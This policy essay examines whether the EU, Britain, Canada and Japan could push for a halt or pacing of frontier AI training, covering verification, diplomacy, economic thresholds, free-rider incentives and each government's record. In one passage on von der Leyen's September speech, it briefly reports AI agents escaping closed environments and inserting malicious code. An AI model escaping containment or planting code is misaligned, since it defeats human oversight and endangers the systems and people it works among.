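Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began working out how to detect secret nuclear tests by their seismic waves. Their work helped make a ban on all nuclear tests practical, and governments signed one in 1996. But the ban has still not come into force, because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Good verification can remove a reason to refuse an agreement, but the agreement still depends on the superpowers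 wanting it.

No middle power has yet verified a limit on frontier training, because no such limit exists. Developing verification methods in advance would be worthwhile even for a government that doubts a halt will ever happen, because the same methods could be used to police limits on the pace of development or a compute cap.

### Joint diplomacy

Governments can also press Washington together. The Évian summit was a useful test because the allies were asking for much less than a halt. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment, so wider access was in America's interest. Von der Leyen told the same meeting that both sides would benefit if the EU used the best models. The summit ended without a deal on trusted partners.

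Access came back two weeks later, probably because Anthropic reassured the White House about the models' safeguards in direct talks, which Ghaffary and Eastland report was the key. Allied complaints may have helped, but there is no public evidence that they did. Allies who could not get a quick exemption for their own hospitals and power grids are unlikely to persuade the same administration to halt frontier training at its most valuable companies.

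The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan might have more success by working with Americans who already want limits. In Évian, Altman called for an international forum to analyse risks and set testing standards, and told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". If the four offered to fund and host such a forum, he and others would have a proposal to support in Washington. The forum could start without a halt, although it would fall far short of one.

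Joint diplomacy would mostly take time and attention, as long as governments only make statements. At the UN General Assembly in September, eight EU member states called for control of frontier models. The Brussels Times says the call had no effect on the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping soon afterwards. If governments threatened sanctions, they would run the same risk of retaliation as with an export ban.

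### Whether they could start an agreement by themselves

The middle-power agreement described earlier needs members that together have 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world GDP in 2026 at 126.3 trillion dollars, so members would need a combined GDP of 25.3 trillion dollars. The world's population is about 8.3 billion, so they would need about 1.66 billion people. The national figures in the table are rounded estimates. The EU's GDP is converted at 1.179 dollars to the euro, the rate assumed in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

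| Economy | GDP | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $22.4tn | 17.7% | 450m | 5.4% |
| Japan | $4.2tn | 3.3% | 123m | 1.5% |
| UK | $4.0tn | 3.2% | 70m | 0.8% |
| Canada | $2.3tn | 1.8% | 42m | 0.5% |
| All four | $32.9tn | 26% | 685m | 8% |
| Needed | $25.3tn | 20% | 1,660m | 20% |

The four pass the test on GDP but fail badly on population. They would pass on GDP even if the estimate of their combined output were a fifth too high. The margin almost disappears if GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries, which gives poorer economies more weight. World output is then 222.8 trillion dollars, and the four produce just over a fifth of it.

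The four would need partners with another 975 million people. South Korea and Australia, the most obvious partners, would add only about 80 million. India, with almost 1.5 billion people, could make up the difference alone. Without India, the four could just reach the total with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, which together have about a billion people.

India would therefore have a strong bargaining position. Its government also seems to want unrestricted access to advanced models, whereas joining the agreement would mean restricting imports of American AI services. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said in Évian that democracies needed such access to protect their infrastructure, according to Clubic. India might still join in return for chips, investment or a share in a jointly built model, but it would have little reason to accept a small offer.

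The EU would be nearly as hard to replace. Britain, Canada and Japan together have 8 per cent of world GDP. To reach 20 per cent without the EU, the United States or China, a coalition would need countries that produce about half of the remaining world GDP. The agreement also relies on sanctions, and any one of the EU's 27 governments could block the EU from adopting them.

### Why each would rather let others act

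A halt would protect every country from a dangerous AI system, including those that did nothing to bring the halt about. Each government therefore does best if others press for the halt, which economists call the free-rider problem.

In the earlier example, a halt was worth 190 billion euros to a country after subtracting the lost income, and the country's support raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point. Suppose the same is true of the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan, and supporting a halt costs each of them 5 billion. A country that supports a halt alone pays 5 billion for an expected gain of 1.9 billion, so it stays silent. If all four support a halt, each can expect to gain 7.6 billion, or 2.6 billion after the cost. But if the other three support it, the fourth does better by staying silent, because it can expect to gain 5.7 billion and pays nothing. Without a binding agreement,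 none will support a halt, although all would be better off if all four did.

Washington could strengthen the temptation to stay silent by giving trusted-partner status to the one country that did. That country would then have better access to American models as well as the benefit of the others' campaign.

The agreement's 20 per cent thresholds deal with part of this problem, because no government would risk 5 billion euros by acting alone. But a small country could still expect the agreement to take effect without it. If Canada stayed out, the other three would still have about 24 per cent of world GDP, and a coalition that included India would easily meet the population threshold. The EU can't expect the same, because the agreement would probably fail without it.

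The planned restrictions on trade with outsiders would discourage free riding only if members enforced them. If Canada stayed out, for example, the EU would have to restrict AI trade with a friendly country whose support it wanted, while both were already under pressure from Washington.

The same problem exists inside the EU. An export ban on ASML's machines would serve all 27 member states, but most of the loss would fall on the Netherlands. The other members could compensate the Dutch. ASML's value added is about 24 billion euros a year, so replacing all of it would cost about 53 euros a year for each person in the EU. Europe could afford that, but the Dutch would want a binding promise of the money before they stopped shipments.

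## What the governments have said and done

None of the EU, the UK, Canada or Japan is known to have proposed a worldwide halt, even though one would cost them relatively little. A low cost therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a country support limits. The EU has come closest, because the president of its Commission publicly backed pacing in September 2026. Since then, its leaders have put far more effort into building and using AI than into slowing it down.

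### Von der Leyen's call for pacing

On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, a European Commission spokesman was still noncommittal about a slowdown. On Wednesday 16 September the Commission's president, von der Leyen, backed one in her State of the Union address, her yearly speech to the European Parliament on her plans. She said the heads of the most advanced AI companies were telling Europe that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models. To pace the frontier." She was referring to AI systems that help to build more capable versions of themselves. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she added, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

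Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she based her argument on the dangers of coming models, which she expected to allow hacking on a new scale and to reach Europe's adversaries soon. She also cited AI agents that had escaped from closed environments or inserted malicious code as an early sign of worse to come.

Von der Leyen did not name a maximum size for training runs or a penalty for exceeding one, so her speech is no evidence that the Commission would accept a halt. The Reuters report carried by Business Standard described her as backing calls for a "pause", but the words it quoted were about pacing. CNA's *EU's von der Leyen to invite frontier labs for talks* described the same speech without using "pause".

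Von der Leyen said she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She gave no date, and by early December there was no public report that the meeting had taken place. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), which lists the initiatives in the speech, has two other entries on AI, one on continuing to work with partners on testing and verification and one on helping industry use AI.

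In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) devoted much of the AI passage to using the technology in hospitals, factories, farms and power grids. She argued that Europe could come out ahead by using AI, as it had with the printing press, which a German invented and printers across Western Europe mastered. She called kickstarting the economy "our number one priority". She wanted others to slow down while Europe got on with adoption.

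### How others received the speech

Von der Leyen openly disagreed with President Trump. He had played down the dangers and written of a conspiracy against AI, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI*. Disagreeing with him was much safer because the heads of several of America's most valuable AI companies shared her view, and Washington could not have punished everyone who called for pacing without also punishing Anthropic and OpenAI.

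Researchers and campaigners who follow EU technology policy were divided over the speech. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) collects some of their reactions. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed its directness about risks but thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent testing of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under human control.

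Uuk's last and most damaging point is that governments supporting the labs' voluntary efforts have no plan for what to do if a lab abandons them, and the Commission's own powers cover only the European market.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accused von der Leyen of praising guardrails while the Commission worked with the technology industry to weaken EU digital rules. He was referring to the AI Omnibus, a law that postpones some of the AI Act's duties. The criticism fairly describes the Commission's general direction, but it has less to do with the pace of AI development, because the postponed duties mainly concern risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the training of frontier models.

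Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, saw the invitation to the labs as a bid for a role in governing frontier AI. She cautioned that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. She thinks Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applied AI, though it doesn't need to win the race for scale. If she is right, a government that leaves the frontier entirely to others will also fall behind in evaluating AI systems and become a less useful partner in any agreement to limit them.

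### The Dublin summit and what followed

EU leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI at an informal summit in Dublin on 13 November. European Council President António Costa had written in his invitation that the pace of AI development made the discussion necessary, according to The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*. Before the meeting, von der Leyen again raised the possibility that AI could escape human control, as Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* reports.

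The leaders held two debates, each with a guest. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, was the guest at the debate on competitiveness and dependence on foreign suppliers. He told them that Europe had the technology and talent it needed to take the lead in AI, and lacked only speed, money and close coordination between member states, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

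Mistral had not joined the American calls for a slowdown. Boursorama's *A Dublin, les dirigeants de l'UE débattent pour la première fois* reports that the company saw them as a tactic to protect the American lead and urged Europe to redouble its efforts. This is surprising, because Mistral is behind the American labs and would gain on them if they slowed down and it did not. Its suspicion makes sense if it expects the limits to bind smaller developers too, or expects the Americans to talk about slowing down without doing it. Mistral also had a commercial reason to ask for faster investment, since it would probably receive some of the money.

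The second guest was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He left Google in 2023 and has warned of profound risks to humanity. In his session, the leaders discussed children's rights, elections, the concentration of market power, cybersecurity and international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). A proposal for a halt would have competed with all of these topics for the leaders' attention.

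Nobody had expected major decisions, and the leaders reached no known agreement on pacing. Estonia and Finland wanted a common EU system for responding to serious AI incidents. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, had said beforehand that Europe must not shy away from new technologies. A response system would help Europe cope with an accident in a foreign lab but would not make one less likely.

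Afterwards Costa called for substantial extra funding, much of it from the EU's next long-term budget, so that Europe could catch up with its competitors. He also thought Europe's experience with the AI Act could help it shape international standards, which he suggested promoting through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. A summit on social policy later that year will focus on AI's effects on society.

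Some of the same leaders were more definite in Paris at the start of December. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a summit where they and the leaders of Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia signed a joint commitment with eight large companies, including Mistral and ASML. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* reports that they promised to speed up AI development in Europe and narrow the gap with the United States and China. Macron said that Europe could win this race and wanted to.

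The companies' projects could add up to 150 billion euros a year to the European economy between 2030 and 2035, according to the joint declaration. That is about 0.8 per cent of the EU's present GDP. The figure is better read as an upper limit, because companies that want public support have reason to be optimistic. A government that backed a halt would still have to forgo part of the projected gain, since some of the projects depend on training advanced models. Mistral and ASML, for example, plan to build computing infrastructure for such training.

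Von der Leyen, who also attended the Paris summit, pointed out there that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, and asked for investment where Europe's dependence was most dangerous. The next day, in a video message to an industry conference, she called for clear rules and human control of AI but described society's adaptation as the greatest obstacle, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026). She also listed advanced models among the capacities Europe was working to strengthen.

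Her two positions are compatible, since pacing would help a follower catch up. But the EU has set budgets and deadlines and collected company signatures for building AI, and has supported pacing only with a speech and an invitation.

### Britain, Canada and Japan

The positions of the UK, Canada and Japan since September are much harder to establish, and none of the three is known to have followed von der Leyen in backing pacing. She named Canada and the UK as partners for joint work on testing models, verification, early warning and AI security, but the announcement came from the EU, and governments could do all of this work without wanting anyone to slow down. She did not name Japan, though it may have been among the "others" she mentioned.

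In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The UK, the EU, Canada and Japan all signed its declaration, along with the United States and China, and so accepted that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. The following May, in Seoul, the four agreed to work on identifying thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, which could have become the basis for a limit. But the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds, and governments used it largely to attract investment. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

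Britain had organised this effort, but in Paris it joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement, which the EU, Canada and Japan all signed. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The statement contained no limits, so Britain's refusal is not evidence that it opposes them. Days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and had it focus more on crime and national security.

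Britain's record on legislation is weaker still. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it has brought none into force and has relied on voluntary testing instead.

Canada has received the most direct invitation to work with the EU. Carney attended the September speech, *State of the Union Address 2026*, as von der Leyen's guest. Von der Leyen (2026) proposed expanding the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance that would also cover AI and cyber security, and suggested a new "associate member" status for the country. Closer ties might eventually make American retaliation less painful for Canada, but Carney's attendance does not commit him to anything in the speech.

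At home, Canada has become less inclined to regulate. A bill that would have set rules for high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament. Carney then appointed the country's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said he would emphasize warnings and regulation less and the economic benefits more. But Canada has its own AI safety institute and supports Bengio's research, so its government has access to people who fear the worst outcomes from AI.

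Japan has preferred voluntary rules from the start. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies that follow the code test their models, report incidents and share information about risks. Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, is meant to promote AI research and use. It lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but sets no fines. Japan could support common testing standards quite easily, but backing a ban on large training runs would be a sharp break from this approach.

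All four have also signed an AI convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in 2024. It commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but places no limit on training. These governments are evidently willing to make binding international commitments about AI, at least when the commitments require little of them and do not restrict the labs.

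| Economy | Words | Money | Law | Treaty proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Von der Leyen backed pacing in September 2026; leaders have since stressed investment and use | About €30bn planned for gigafactories, most of it private | AI Act: the Commission can restrict a model in the EU but can't cap training | No halt; eight member states called at the UN for control of frontier models |
| UK | Led on safety in 2023; no clear position on pacing since September 2026 | Twentyfold expansion of public AI computing; AI Security Institute | Promised rules for the most powerful models in 2024; none in force | No halt |
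| Canada | Partner in the EU's plans for testing; no clear position on pacing | Up to C$2bn for computing | AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | No halt |
| Japan | Supports voluntary international rules; no clear position on pacing | At least ¥10tn for chips and AI, including loan guarantees | AI law of 2025 promotes use and sets no fines | No halt; led work on the G7's voluntary code |

Public opinion does little to explain these positions. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned, a larger share than in Canada, the UK or Japan. Of those three countries, Japan was the least concerned. Yet the American president rejects the warnings, and the Canadian government has moved away from regulation.

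Worry about AI in daily life is also different from support for a halt. In a YouGov poll of January 2025, 60 per cent of Britons favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. The poll was commissioned by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban, and a ban is easy to support when nobody mentions its cost. Still, a British government that proposed one would probably have the support of many voters.

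### What might explain the pattern

Low economic exposure poorly explains the EU's support for pacing. By the rough estimates given earlier, ASML's sales are a larger share of EU GDP than DeepMind's wage bill is of Britain's. If the least exposed governments spoke up first, von der Leyen would not have spoken before the British government. This comparison is weak because the differences are small and several figures are missing, but the timing is better evidence. In 2025 the Commission described European AI as essential to the continent's independence, according to Soares and Jahangir, and a year later its president wanted frontier development to slow down. Europe's exposure had not fallen in between, and if anything it had grown, because ASML was selling far more machines.

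The number of accidents and the tone of the people running the labs had changed, and von der Leyen cited both. Fear of accidents therefore explains her change of position much better than cost does, although she may also have seen a chance to make Europe look relevant. But all four governments had heard of the same accidents, so fear can't explain why only one is known to have spoken up.

Industrial ambition helps explain why none has gone further. It is clearest in the EU, where France has Mistral, the Netherlands has ASML, and the two countries' leaders chaired the Paris summit on speeding up. Finland asked for a common response to AI incidents in November, then signed the commitment to accelerate in December. A government can evidently worry about accidents and still want its companies to build faster, perhaps because it doubts that its own restraint would prevent any.

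Dependence on Washington makes open pressure on the United States risky, which fits the fact that no government has threatened sanctions or an export ban to get a slowdown. It also makes building AI at home more attractive, as von der Leyen's remarks in Paris show. She still contradicted Trump, but this carried little risk because she made no threat and asked for something that leading American executives had already requested. That keeps S, the loss a government incurs by giving support, close to zero in the earlier inequality. Japan relies on American troops for its defence and has been the most cautious of the four, which also fits, though it preferred voluntary rules before this dispute began.

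Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and four economies can cover at most four of them. These four cover fewer, because all four governments want an AI industry and depend heavily on the United States. We can't tell from them what a rich country without those ambitions or that dependence would do. The governments also influence one another, as the EU's plans with Britain and Canada show.

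None of these governments has proposed a halt, even though some people argue that one would cost their countries little. They may doubt that, see no way to bring a halt about, or care more about catching up. We can infer much less from this about whether they would accept a halt that the US and China had already agreed on. No American government has offered them one, and a government might sign a halt that it would never campaign for.
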